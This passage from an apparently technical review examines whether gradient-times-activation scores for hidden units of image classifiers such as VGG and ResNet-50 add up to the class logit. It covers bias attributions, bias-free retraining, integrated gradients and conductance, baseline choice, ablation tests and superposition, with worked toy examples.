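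These two points show that there is no contradiction, but they don't explain why the correlation falls sharply at the pixels. Usually only one convolution, sometimes with batch normalization, separates the pixels from the first ReLU layer. The totals at the pixels and at that ReLU layer differ by exactly the bias attributions of this first layer, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The correlation can therefore drop sharply between them only if these attributions vary a good deal between images. The nonlinearity of later layers affects the difference only through the derivatives that multiply the biases.

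Here the result for the gazelle image seems to conflict with the 2024 result. In VGG-16, the first layer's bias attributions total only 0.097, and the overall total goes from 15.8 at the first layer to 15.7 at the pixels. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues say that similar totals across hidden layers are typical of other images too, but they give no figures for those images. If first-layer bias attributions are always this small in VGG-16, its correlation should stay about the same all the way to the pixels.

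One possible explanation is that the networks were trained on pixel values with different ranges. Grabska-Barwińska notes that the range was 255 for some networks in the survey and 1 for others. The original VGG networks belong to the first group, while the versions in PyTorch's standard collection take pixels between about −2 and 3. If two networks begin training with weights of similar size, the one with the wider pixel range will produce much larger activations in its first layer, so a bias of 0.1 will matter much less. Larger weights could compensate for smaller pixels, but the difference in range is one reason the first layer's biases might be negligible in one version of VGG and important in another.

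The definition of a pixel could matter as well. Programs usually subtract an average colour m from the raw pixel p, and the network receives x = p − m. The two possible totals are different:

Σ p · ∂f/∂x = Σ x · ∂f/∂x + Σ m · ∂f/∂x

The subtraction acts like another layer of biases, so a total for raw pixels has a source of error that a total for prepared pixels doesn't. For a given m, the extra term depends on the sum of the gradients, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the whole image brightens evenly. In another of Grabska-Barwińska's tests, the VGG networks and InceptionV1 were among the most robust when every pixel shifted by the same amount. This suggests that the term is modest for them, but the test measured accuracy, which wouldn't reveal an equal change in every class's logit.

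Cancellation may make early-layer totals sensitive to small terms in any case. Melander and colleagues found that in the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tend to have large negative ones. The total is then a small difference between two large sums, so a bias attribution that is small compared with either sum can be large compared with the total. They computed contributions with integrated gradients on a network with batch normalization, so their result is only indirect evidence about pixel totals in a network like VGG11.

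The gazelle example may also be unusual because its score is for the class the photograph shows, and its logit is high, at 23.7. The 2024 test used random classes, so nearly all its images showed something other than the class being scored. If the bias attribution varies by 1 or 2 between images, that variation would be hard to notice beside a logit of 23.7, but it could easily reorder images whose logits are within 1 or 2 of each other.

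### Newer convolutional networks

The networks in these tests were already old (AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG and InceptionV1 from 2014, and ResNet from 2015), but research on hidden units still relies on them. In 2026, Melander and colleagues computed contributions for ResNet-50 on the same 50,000 validation images that the 2024 test used. They tried the plain product of activation and gradient, which they describe as "prone to noisy fluctuations", but chose integrated gradients as their standard method. Completeness mattered to them because they wanted to add up the contributions within a channel and read the sum as the channel's net effect. They compared the methods by how sparse the contributions were, which doesn't show how closely the totals from the plain product follow the logit.

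There is good reason to doubt that the older results extend to later designs such as EfficientNet (2019), which combines batch normalization with SiLU activations and multiplicative gates. Its gap between the summed scores and the class logit therefore includes errors that no bias attribution accounts for, as well as the implicit biases that already lower the correlation in VGG11.

ConvNeXt, from 2022, replaces batch normalization with layer normalization and ReLU with GELU. It averages its last channels over the image, then applies layer normalization and a linear classifier. This final normalization uses a stabilizing constant of 0.000001, so if the activations entering it have a variance of 1, the gradient-times-activation scores just before it add up to only about a millionth of the total just after it.

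Correlation would be a particularly poor measure for such a layer. If the variance of the activations were the same for every image, the tiny totals would be an exact rescaling of the larger ones, and their correlation with the logit would be 1. In practice, the variance differs between images, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could be as large as the totals. A test of ConvNeXt would therefore need to measure the gap at each layer as well as the correlation.

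## Ways to make the total match the logit

To make the layer total match the logit, you can add the bias attributions to it, train a network without biases, or replace the gradient at the image with an average of gradients along a path. Only the first method leaves both the network and the scores unchanged.

### Counting the biases

In a piecewise-linear network, the logit equals the layer total plus the bias attributions of all later layers, so reporting both accounts for the logit exactly, without retraining. Subtracting the total from the logit gives the sum of the bias attributions. Computing each attribution separately is worthwhile only if you want to know which layers or positions the sum comes from.

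The drawback is that the bias attributions don't belong to any unit in the layer being explained. For the small network at the input (2, 1), the pixel scores are 2 and 5 and the biases contribute −4.5. Splitting the pixel scores by sign would show an excitatory total of 7 and no inhibition, because only the biases lower the logit from 7 to 2.5. The gazelle photograph is a more extreme case. At the ResNet-50 layer whose total is −9.5, later biases add 27.8 to give a logit of 18.3. The sum is correct, but it hardly helps identify which units in that layer support "gazelle".

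A convolutional layer adds its bias at every position, so bias attributions have positions in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the attribution at one position reflects the importance of the whole patch under the filter, which attributions to single pixels cannot show. Their FullGrad map combines these attributions across layers, but it first takes absolute values and rescales each channel, so the map no longer adds up to the logit. It also omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position.

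Grabska-Barwińska tested how well such maps find the parts of an image that matter to VGG-16. The test deletes pixels, starting with those the map ranks lowest, until the predicted class changes. The better the map, the more pixels can be deleted before this happens. Maps made for other photographs serve as a control, because deleting pixels in the order given by a smooth map does less damage than using a speckled one, whatever the image contains. Gradient-times-activation maps beat bias maps at every layer, with p-values from below 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻¹³⁰. Averaging the activation maps of the top three layers also beat a version of FullGrad. These results suggest that bias terms, although needed to make the total match the logit, are a poor guide to which parts of the image matter.

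### Training a network without biases

In a piecewise-linear network without biases, the scores add up to the logit at every layer. Setting the biases to zero all at once ruins most networks with batch normalization, so Grabska-Barwińska shrank them gradually while retraining. In ResNet-50, these biases came from the learned shifts and stored means of the normalization layers, so both were shrunk while the scales and variances stayed fixed. Each reduction followed 200 training steps of 64 images. Using 200 reductions worked best, which took about 2.6 million images, or roughly two passes through ImageNet. Some further training followed with the biases at zero.

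The new network was trained to reproduce the original network's outputs instead of the correct labels. Training divided all logits by 100 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the new network had to match the pattern across all 1,000 classes, not just the top one. Dividing by 10, 50 or 1,000 made accuracy fall further than dividing by 100 when the biases reached zero, and made it harder to recover.

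VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its own, without a systematic search for the best training settings. In the new ResNet-50, the total at every layer matched the logit.

However, the bias-free copy's logit for the gazelle is 20.2 instead of the original 18.3, so these exact scores explain a different network. Grabska-Barwińska found that the two versions' score maps were similar only in the top two layers. In the first convolutional layer, the correlation dropped to about 0.3. Someone explaining a ResNet-50 already in use therefore can't rely on scores from its bias-free copy, except perhaps near the output. The copy's scores are a better substitute for VGG-16, whose maps barely changed.

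Exact totals improved some of the maps. In the pixel-deletion test, signed maps from the bias-free ResNet-50 were better at most hidden layers, with p-values from below 10⁻⁹ at layer 2 to below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at layer 9. But the top two layers, which already gave the best maps, did not improve. When the test ignored signs, the best maps allowed about 10% more of the image to be deleted than maps made for other photographs did, and the median difference between the original and bias-free networks was zero.

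Grabska-Barwińska bases the conclusion that completeness isn't essential on this evidence. It is good evidence about heat maps, but the test uses only the ranking of the pixels, not the sum of their scores. Retraining could make it possible to compare excitation with inhibition at an early layer without changing the quality of the best heat map.

Another option is to train without biases from the start. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) and compared each network with an otherwise identical one that had biases. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest:

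| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG-16 | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56 | 91.12 |

The accuracy loss is negligible for VGG-16. For ResNet-50 it is 1.44 percentage points, which raises the error rate by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. Both versions of this ResNet-50 use a special initialization in place of batch normalization, so the comparison doesn't include any accuracy lost by giving up normalization. Training took 100 passes through ImageNet, or about 17 hours for AlexNet, 67 for ResNet-50 and 100 for VGG-16 on one graphics card.

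A network without biases also gives every class a logit of zero when the input is all zeros, so it can't have a default guess. Reducing an image's contrast by multiplying its prepared pixel values by a constant doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this with AlexNet, whose accuracy fell sharply on low-contrast images when it had biases and stayed the same when it had none. This insensitivity to contrast is an advantage for most photographs, but it would be a handicap in a task where overall contrast is a clue to the class.

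### Building the logit from concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, changed the network further so that each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts, which are patterns the network detects. They started from B-cos networks, whose units have no biases and compute

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where w is a weight vector of length 1, cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a constant greater than 1. The cosine factor makes the output large only if the input lines up with the weights. On any one image this factor is just a number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the image. A chain of such layers is again a weighted sum.

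At a chosen layer, they inserted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the activations at each position from a few concepts out of a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. Later layers receive only the rebuilt activations. The logit is therefore

f = Σ_k Σ_ij w_ijk · U_ijk

where U_ijk is the activation of concept k at row i and column j, and w_ijk is its weight on this image. The rebuilt activations are an imperfect copy of the layer, but they are what the classifier actually uses, so nothing is missing from the logit it outputs.

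This method also reduced ImageNet accuracy, by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks, in two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. That figure excludes any accuracy lost by switching from an ordinary network to a B-cos network. Allowing more concepts per image raised accuracy but made the explanations longer. Earlier layers needed more concepts than later ones to reach the same accuracy.

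Two methods can give scores that add up exactly to the output but divide it differently among the inputs. For example, a single B-cos unit with w = (1, 0), B = 2 and an input of (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. FaCT's method treats the cosine as fixed and assigns 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second. Gradient-times-input also differentiates the cosine, and assigns 2.952 and −1.152. These scores also add up to 1.8, by Euler's theorem, because doubling the input doubles the output. The second score is negative because increasing the second input turns the input vector away from the weights, an effect that holding the cosine constant removes.

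A network without biases may still need a constant. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that their autoencoders sometimes learned concepts active on more than 60% of the data, and suggest that these may replace the average activation that a bias would normally supply. At an early block, a small set of concepts contributed to every decision, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. Hesse and colleagues likewise suspect that their networks compensate for missing biases by averaging over a layer. If so, a bias-free network could rebuild something like a bias from units that are nearly always active. Its totals would match its logits, but part of each total would come from units that carry little information about the specific image.

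### Averaging the gradient along a path

The third remedy keeps the network and changes the score. Choose a path that takes the layer's activations from a baseline h′ to their values h on the image, and let α run from 0 to 1 along it. By the chain rule, the logit changes along the path at the rate

df/dα = Σ_j (∂f/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα)

Integrating both sides gives

f(h) − f(h′) = Σ_j ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα

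The integral for unit j is its score. For any path, the scores sum to the change in the logit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) makes this point for attributions to a network's input. The derivation assumes that the whole signal passes through the chosen layer, but not that the network is piecewise linear, so it also covers networks with smooth activation functions and normalization layers.

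Melander and colleagues describe two such paths for hidden layers in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. The simpler one is a straight line in activation space, which treats the hidden layer as if it were the network's input. All activations then grow in proportion from the baseline, and the score becomes

(h_j − h′_j) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) dα

The other path starts from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and fades the real image in along a straight line in pixel space. The hidden activations follow wherever the earlier layers take them, which is usually along a curve. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced the resulting score as conductance. They defined it as the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that flows through the unit:

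Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα

Because x_i − x′_i is the rate at which pixel i changes along the path, summing (x_i − x′_i) · ∂h_j/∂x_i over the pixels gives dh_j/dα. Conductance is therefore the general path score taken along the path that the image traces. Melander and colleagues credit the idea to a 2019 retina study by Tanaka and colleagues, but the formula is the same.

Both scores reduce to gradient-times-activation in a special case. If ∂f/∂h_j stays constant along the path, it comes out of the integral, and what remains is

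(∂f/∂h_j) · (h_j − h′_j)

When the baseline activation is zero, this is the ordinary product of gradient and activation. Using gradient-times-activation therefore means assuming that the later layers respond to the unit the same way along the whole path as at its end. If the earlier layers are also linear along the path, conductance reduces further to the sum over pixels of gradient times input passing through the unit.

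Dhamdhere and colleagues give two toy examples of what goes wrong when the gradient isn't constant, both corrected here for slips in print. The first has the same shape as Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function. The output has levelled off at 1, so the hidden unit's gradient-times-activation score is zero, but conductance gives it 1. In the second, the unit's value is x and the output is ReLU(x − 1). At x = 1.1 the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1. Conductance gives 0.1, because the output stays at 0 until x reaches 1. The score's excess of 1 is the bias attribution with its sign reversed.

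The small network shows how the methods compare at the input (2, 1), where the logit is 2.5:

| Method | Baseline | Scores | Total | Logit at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path in the hidden layer | All activations zero | 6, −4, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hidden layer, path traced by the input | Both pixels zero | 6, −2, 0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients for the pixels | Both pixels zero | 0, 4 | 4 | −1.5 |

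In each row, the total plus the logit at the baseline is 2.5. The straight hidden path gives the same scores as gradient-times-activation because only a linear layer follows, and its gradients are constant. The pixel scores are very different from the gradient-times-input scores of 2 and 5. For the first third of the path, h_1 is off and the gradient for x_1 is −2. After that, h_1 is on and the gradient is 1. The gradient averages zero over the whole path, so x_1 gets a score of zero.

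All these methods agree in a piecewise-linear network without biases. Fading the image doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the gradients stay constant and the hidden activations also follow a straight line. Hesse and colleagues prove this agreement for the pixels and extend the result to functions of degree k, where integrated gradients from zero equals gradient-times-input divided by k. For the product x_1·x_2, this changes the scores from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.5, which removes the double counting.

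They also compared each pixel's gradient-times-input score with its integrated-gradients score on ImageNet. The average difference, as a percentage of the integrated-gradients score, was 97.8% in the ordinary VGG-16 and 0.4% in the bias-free version. They attribute the 0.4% to numerical error.

### What the baseline changes

To recover the logit, the logit at the baseline must be added to the total, which is easy to forget. The main text of Melander and colleagues' paper describes contributions as summing to the output, while the appendix correctly says they sum to the change in output. In a network with biases, a black image still has nonzero logits, so the total differs from the logit by a constant that depends on the class and the baseline.

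Changing the baseline also changes the individual scores, even when the network, the image and the unit's activation stay the same. The second hidden unit scores −4 against an empty layer because its activation rises from 0 to 2. It scores −2 against a black image because its bias already switches it on, so its activation rises only from 1 to 2. Both scores are correct, but the inhibitory total is 4 with the first baseline and 2 with the second. Any statement about how much inhibition an image produces therefore has to name the baseline, even if the scores are complete.

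Zero is a natural baseline for a layer of ReLUs, where it means every unit is off. But perhaps no real image turns every unit off, and the later layers may respond to an all-zero layer in ways unrelated to how they respond to photographs. A baseline image produces activations that the network can actually have, but any pixel identical to the baseline gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, the black feathers of a blackbird would score zero. Lundstrom and colleagues list several repairs that others have tried, including averaging over a black and a white baseline, using training images as baselines, and replacing the fade from black with a gradual removal of blur.

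If you average the scores over several baselines, their total is the logit minus the average of the baseline logits. For the small network, the baseline (1, 1) has a logit of 1.5 and gives the hidden units scores of 3, −2 and 0. Averaging these with the scores from the baseline (0, 0), which has a logit of −1.5, gives 4.5, −2 and 0. These add up to 2.5, the network's logit, because the two baseline logits cancel. But nothing about the network singles out this pair of baselines, so the match is no reason to prefer these scores.

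The scores depend on the path as well as the starting point. Suppose the later layers compute min(h_1, h_2), and fading in the image first raises h_1 from 0 to 2, then raises h_2 from 0 to 1, and finally lowers h_1 to 0.5. Raising h_1 changes nothing while h_2 is zero, raising h_2 adds 1 to the output, and lowering h_1 subtracts 0.5, so the conductances are −0.5 for h_1 and 1 for h_2. A straight path from zero to the same final activations gives 0.5 for h_1 and 0 for h_2. Both pairs add up to the output of 0.5, but conductance gives h_1 a negative score even though raising h_1 can never lower the minimum.

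Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of requirements, including completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false. The argument borrows a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost, but a logit can fall when an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues restored a version of the claim by adding a requirement that rules out negative scores for inputs that can only raise the output. The conductance of h_1 in the example violates this requirement because the path through activation space doubles back.

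*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of requirements that only integrated gradients satisfies. One set combines completeness with linearity, a score of zero for inputs that the function ignores, and a condition on how scores compare between inputs. If you treat the hidden layer as the input, these results support using the straight path in activation space, but they don't determine where the path should start.

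### How many steps to take

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so it averages the gradient at a number of points along the path. Too few points bring back a gap. This is what happens to the pixel scores of the small network at (2, 1) with evenly spaced points, the last of them at the image itself:

| Steps | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
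| 10 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 4.01 | 4.03 |
| Exact integral | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With one step, the method is gradient-times-input. The error at ten steps arises entirely because h_1 switches on between two steps, a third of the way along the path. A deep network has many such switches, and the errors they cause may partly cancel.

Completeness can be checked directly, because the total should equal the logit minus its value at the baseline. Any difference is numerical error, and one can add steps until it is small enough. Individual scores can still be inaccurate when the difference is small, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

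Lundstrom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Hesse and colleagues found that about 128 steps were enough for pixel scores in AlexNet, using the scores from 300 steps as a reference. Hidden layers may need fewer steps because fewer ReLUs lie between them and the logit. At the last hidden layer of the small network, a single step is exact.

Conductance needs some care to compute efficiently. Applying its definition pixel by pixel would take a separate backward pass for every hidden unit at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues' implementation scaled so poorly that they limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Melander and colleagues avoid this by recording the activations at each step and using

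score_j ≈ Σ_k (∂f/∂h_j at step k) · (h_j at step k − h_j at step k − 1)

This takes one forward and one backward pass per step, regardless of the number of units. The changes in activation add up exactly to h_j − h′_j, so the only error comes from sampling the later gradients too coarsely.

Melander and colleagues used ten steps, which took about three times as long to run as the simple product. They wanted completeness, less noise, and nonzero scores for units whose gradient vanishes at the image. Averaging over ten points should help with all three, but ten is fewer than usually recommended. Completeness holds for the exact integral, and they don't report how closely their ten-step totals match the change in the logit.

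They found that gradient-times-activation and integrated gradients gave similarly sparse maps in ResNet-50, so their results didn't require choosing integrated gradients. They still recommend gradient-times-activation for large-scale analysis, since it takes less compute. When they trace a hidden channel's contribution back to the pixels, they use a gradient-times-input version to save time, even though they derived an exact one. The resulting pictures therefore don't add up to the integrated-gradients scores they used to select the channels.

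## Whether a matching total makes the individual scores right

A layer total can match the logit on every image even if the individual scores are wrong. Dividing the total equally among the units doesn't change the total, and shuffling the scores also preserves the excitatory and inhibitory totals. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units of the small network have scores of 6, −4 and 0. If these are shuffled to −4, 0 and 6, the input looks as tense as before, but the unit that raises the logit most now has a negative score, and a unit that is switched off has the highest score. Checking individual scores requires changing the units and recording what happens to the logit.

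### Removing one unit or several

The simplest such test is ablation, which sets a unit to zero and leaves the rest of its layer alone. The unit's effect is the resulting fall in the logit:

effect_i = f(h) − f(h with h_i = 0)

At (2, 1), where the logit is 2.5, ablation gives these results for the small network:

| Set to zero | Fall in the logit | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 6 | 6 |
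| h_2 | −4 | −4 |
| x_1 | 1 | 2 |
| x_2 | 5 | 5 |
| x_1 and x_2 | 4 | 7 |

The hidden units' scores are exactly right. The score of x_2 is right too, but the score of x_1 is twice its effect, and the two pixel scores together overstate the effect of removing both pixels.

A formula from Ancona and colleagues explains the error for x_1. A unit's effect equals its activation times the average gradient as that unit alone rises from zero to its actual value:

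effect_i = h_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h_i dα, with unit i at αh_i and every other unit at its actual value

Gradient-times-activation uses the gradient at the end of the path instead of this average. As x_1 rises from 0 to 2 with x_2 fixed at 1, the logit stays flat until x_1 reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. The average slope is 0.5, which gives x_1 an effect of 1, but the final slope is 1, which gives it a score of 2. Integrated gradients also averages the gradient, but it raises both pixels together and gives x_1 a score of 0.

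No other pair of pixel scores could match every row of the table. To match the single removals, the scores would have to be 1 and 5, which add up to 6. But removing both pixels lowers the logit by only 4, because the pixels interact. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) scores groups of pixels instead. It finds the groups using second derivatives, which show how one pixel's gradient changes as another pixel changes. A ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the method first replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

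As a formula, sensitivity-n requires that

Σ_{i in S} score_i = f(x) − f(x with every feature in S set to 0)

for every set S of n features. Since nonlinear networks generally can't satisfy this for every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides agree. For each input they drew 100 random sets of a given size and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the change in the output. They averaged the result over 1,000 inputs and repeated it for sizes from a single feature up to about 80% of them.

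Scores based on removing single features were the most accurate for small sets of features, but their correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients captured the joint effect of many features better. In one digit classifier with a smooth activation function, gradient-times-input came closer to the single-removal scores than the other gradient methods did. On Inception V3, a much larger network, all the gradient methods predicted poorly whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. These tests removed pixels and words rather than hidden units, so they cover the hardest case for gradient-times-activation, where the whole network lies between the scored features and the output.

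Faithfulness correlation, which some papers call μFidelity, is the same calculation for one set size m:

μF = Corr_S ( Σ_{i in S} score_i , f(h) − f(h with S set to 0) ), with |S| = m

The correlation can be high even if individual scores are wrong. If a layer has 100,000 units and each set contains 10,000, one unit's score is a tiny part of any sum that includes it, so it could be badly wrong without noticeably lowering the correlation.

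### The last layer

At the last linear layer, gradient-times-activation always has a faithfulness correlation of 1. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* for concepts, which are directions in a layer's activation space. They write each image's activations as a weighted sum of concepts and use a concept's weight in place of a unit's activation. The proof also covers individual units, because each unit can be treated as its own concept.

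The proof is short. At the last layer, the logit is

f = Σ_i w_i h_i + b

Setting the units in S to zero removes their terms from the logit and changes nothing else, so the logit falls by Σ_{i in S} w_i h_i. The gradient for unit i is w_i, so this is also the sum of the scores for the units in S. The two quantities in the correlation are therefore equal for every set.

Gradient-times-input, which Fel and colleagues call "optimal" on this test, ties with several other methods. Any scores of the form a · w_i h_i + c, with a positive, also reach a correlation of 1, because multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation and the offsets c add the same amount to every set's sum. One such method is RISE, which multiplies the units by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the output over the runs that leave unit i at full strength. For the small network's hidden units it gives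 4.5, −0.5 and 1.5. These add up to 5.5, although the logit is 2.5, and the third unit gets 1.5 although it is off and removing it changes nothing. So a perfect faithfulness correlation doesn't imply that the total or the individual scores are correct.

A companion theorem covers two tests that depend only on the ranking. One removes concepts in order from the highest score to the lowest and records how fast the logit falls; the other starts from nothing and adds them back. At the last layer, any method that ranks the concepts by their true contributions does as well as possible on both. (The printed proof gives integrated gradients half its correct value at this layer. The slip doesn't affect either theorem, since halving every score changes neither a correlation nor a ranking.)

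The proof applies only to the last layer because it assumes that the effect of removing a set of units is the sum of the effects of removing each one. One layer earlier, there is a ReLU between the units and the logit. Removing one unit can switch that ReLU on or off, which changes how much the other units affect the logit. In the small network, h_3 is off at (2, 1), so it has no influence on the gradient for x_1. Setting x_1 to zero turns h_3 on, which adds 1 to the logit.

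The same argument applies to other targets that depend linearly on the scored layer. A hidden unit's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of the layer that feeds it, plus a bias, so the scores match ablation exactly when only one convolution separates the scored layer from the target. This result applies to studies of inhibition that explain a hidden feature by the layer just before it, but not to scores for a class logit many layers later.

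Fel and colleagues also ran all three tests on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50, with eight scoring methods and ten ImageNet classes. On average, the scores became more faithful towards the end of the network. The quality of the concepts improved too, which may explain part of this trend. *ConSim* (2025), which measures how well concept-based explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, cites the theorem as its reason for using gradient-times-input, "for its simplicity and efficiency". This reason is sound for concepts from the penultimate layer but much weaker for those from other layers.

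### Saturation and wrong signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to using gradient-times-activation to measure a hidden unit's importance. The score fails the ablation test in both of their toy examples. In the first, the output levels off, and the unit's score is 1 below its effect. In the second, the output stays at zero until the unit passes a threshold, and the score is 1 above the unit's effect.

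These examples also have the wrong total, so they leave open whether a correct total would prevent such errors. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that the threshold example can be extended to give a score with the wrong sign, but they don't show how. The following network has this fault even though its total is correct:

f = 3 · ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − x_1

At (1.2, 1), the output is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The gradients are 2 and −3, so the scores are 2.4 and −3, which add up to −0.6 as they must in a network without biases. The positive score of x_1 suggests that it raises the output. But setting x_1 to zero raises the output from −0.6 to 0, so x_1 lowers it by 0.6. As x_1 grows from zero to x_2, the output falls at a rate of 1 and reaches −1. It then rises at a rate of 2, but only gets back to −0.6 by the time x_1 reaches 1.2.

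Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two scores, because it agrees with gradient-times-input in any network without biases. So removing the biases or averaging along a path makes the scores add up to the logit, but doesn't necessarily correct the sign of a unit's score.

How often this happens in trained networks has to be measured. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with ablation in an Inception network, using 100 ImageNet images. For each image and each measure, they took the ten highest-ranked filters from nine hidden layers, removed them one at a time and recorded how far the top class's logit fell. They ran a similar comparison on a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

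They also tried a quite different test. For a set of five ImageNet classes, they picked the filters with the highest average scores and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. If a measure finds the filters that matter for a class, the classifier should do well. This table gives the results of both tests, with conductance standing for the version of integrated gradients that follows the image's own path through the hidden layer:

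| Test | Gradient-times-activation | Conductance | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ablation, Inception | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with ablation, review network | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Classifier accuracy, 5 filters | 56.9% | 68.9% | 46.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, 20 filters | 84.4% | 87.8% | 60.5% |

Gradient-times-activation agreed best with ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this is partly an artefact because removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient in one large step. But if the score is meant to estimate the effect of removing a single filter, this similarity is why it works. The result counts against their objection, at least for this use, because it means saturation and wrong signs can't have been common among the filters they tested.

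The test has limits. Each measure was judged on the ten filters it scored highest, so the correlations don't all describe the same filters. A filter's score is a sum over all its positions, so errors at single positions may cancel. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would be the same if every score were twice the true effect. The 0.99 for the review network is less surprising because only max pooling and a layer of ten units come between the scored filters and the final linear step.

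Conductance does better on the classifier test, clearly with five filters and by about three percentage points with twenty. With roughly 400 test images in all, the smaller difference could easily be noise. The test also measures only whether a filter carries information about the class, which a filter can do even if the network doesn't use that information.

Hamblin and colleagues checked the signs of the scores directly. For tense images of 20 units in each of five layers of InceptionV1, they generated new images to strengthen either the positive or the negative part of the score pattern in the preceding layer. The positive versions raised the target unit's activation and the negative versions lowered it. This supports the signs of the scores as a group between neighbouring layers, where the last-layer argument gives the most reason to expect the signs to be right.

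### Large scores from irrelevant features

A score can match ablation and still mislead someone who wants to know what an image contains. Suppose a network has to report how strongly a feature a is present, and one of its hidden units also responds to an unrelated feature b:

h_1 = ReLU(a + b)
h_2 = ReLU(b)
output = h_1 − h_2

The output correctly equals a as long as neither feature is negative. For an image with a = 0 and b = 5, both hidden units have an activation of 5, their scores are 5 and −5, and the total matches the output of zero. Removing either unit changes the output by exactly that unit's score, so the scores pass every test so far. But the image does not contain a, and its pattern of strong excitation and strong inhibition looks the same as the pattern from an image with evidence both for and against a.

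Superposition can produce this pattern, because features that share units interfere with each other and the network uses negative weights to cancel the interference. To test whether trained networks produce such scores, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the task needs two hidden units per number, or 12 in all. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units and kept the best of 1,000 runs for each size. During training, each number had a 99% chance of being zero, because sharing units works best when features rarely occur together.

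They then set one number at a time to 1 or −1, left the others at zero, and computed the excitatory and inhibitory totals from the hidden layer to each of the six outputs. With 12 hidden units, each input excited only its own output, and every other total was zero. With fewer units, each input also excited and inhibited other outputs, and these amounts grew as the hidden layer shrank. The narrower networks still gave roughly the right answers on these inputs, since excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output. Their errors grew when several numbers were nonzero at once.

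A second set of networks computed "exclusive or" for six pairs of inputs, where an output should be on when exactly one input of the pair is on. This requires some inhibition even with plenty of units. When both inputs are on, a hidden unit that detects "either" excites the output, and a unit that detects "both" has to cancel that excitation. The version with 12 hidden units showed only this useful inhibition. The narrower versions also had large cancelling scores from irrelevant pairs, which looked the same as the useful inhibition.

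In a toy network, you can tell the two kinds apart because you know which inputs matter. In a full-sized network nobody knows this in advance, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign. If an image gets large scores because of interference, it should get them for many unrelated features at once. They selected the m images with the largest scores for each of n features and computed the share of distinct images:

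U = (number of different images selected) / (n · m)

With 20 features and 100 images each, U is 1 if all 2,000 selected images are different, and 0.05 if every feature selects the same 100 images.

In InceptionV1, they computed U for 20 random units per layer. When they selected images by how strongly they activated each unit, U stayed close to 1 throughout the network. When they selected images by the sum of the absolute scores in the preceding layer, which is E + I, U fell substantially in the deeper layers. Different units therefore respond most strongly to different images, but in the deeper layers their summed scores are largest on many of the same images. Squaring the scores before adding them, which gives more weight to a few large scores than to many small ones, reduced this overlap somewhat.

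The overlap could also mean that some images contain many features. But Hamblin and colleagues point out that the images shared by at least 15 of the 20 features tend to show one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The overlap could also come from images that strongly activate the preceding layer, since these would produce large scores of both signs for most features, whether or not the features share units. Dividing each image's scores by the overall size of its activations would help distinguish this effect from superposition.

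If superposition is the cause, making the scores add up more closely to the logit won't help. The cancelling scores accurately describe the arithmetic, and the mistake is to read each unit as a single feature.

### Removing groups of channels in ResNet-50

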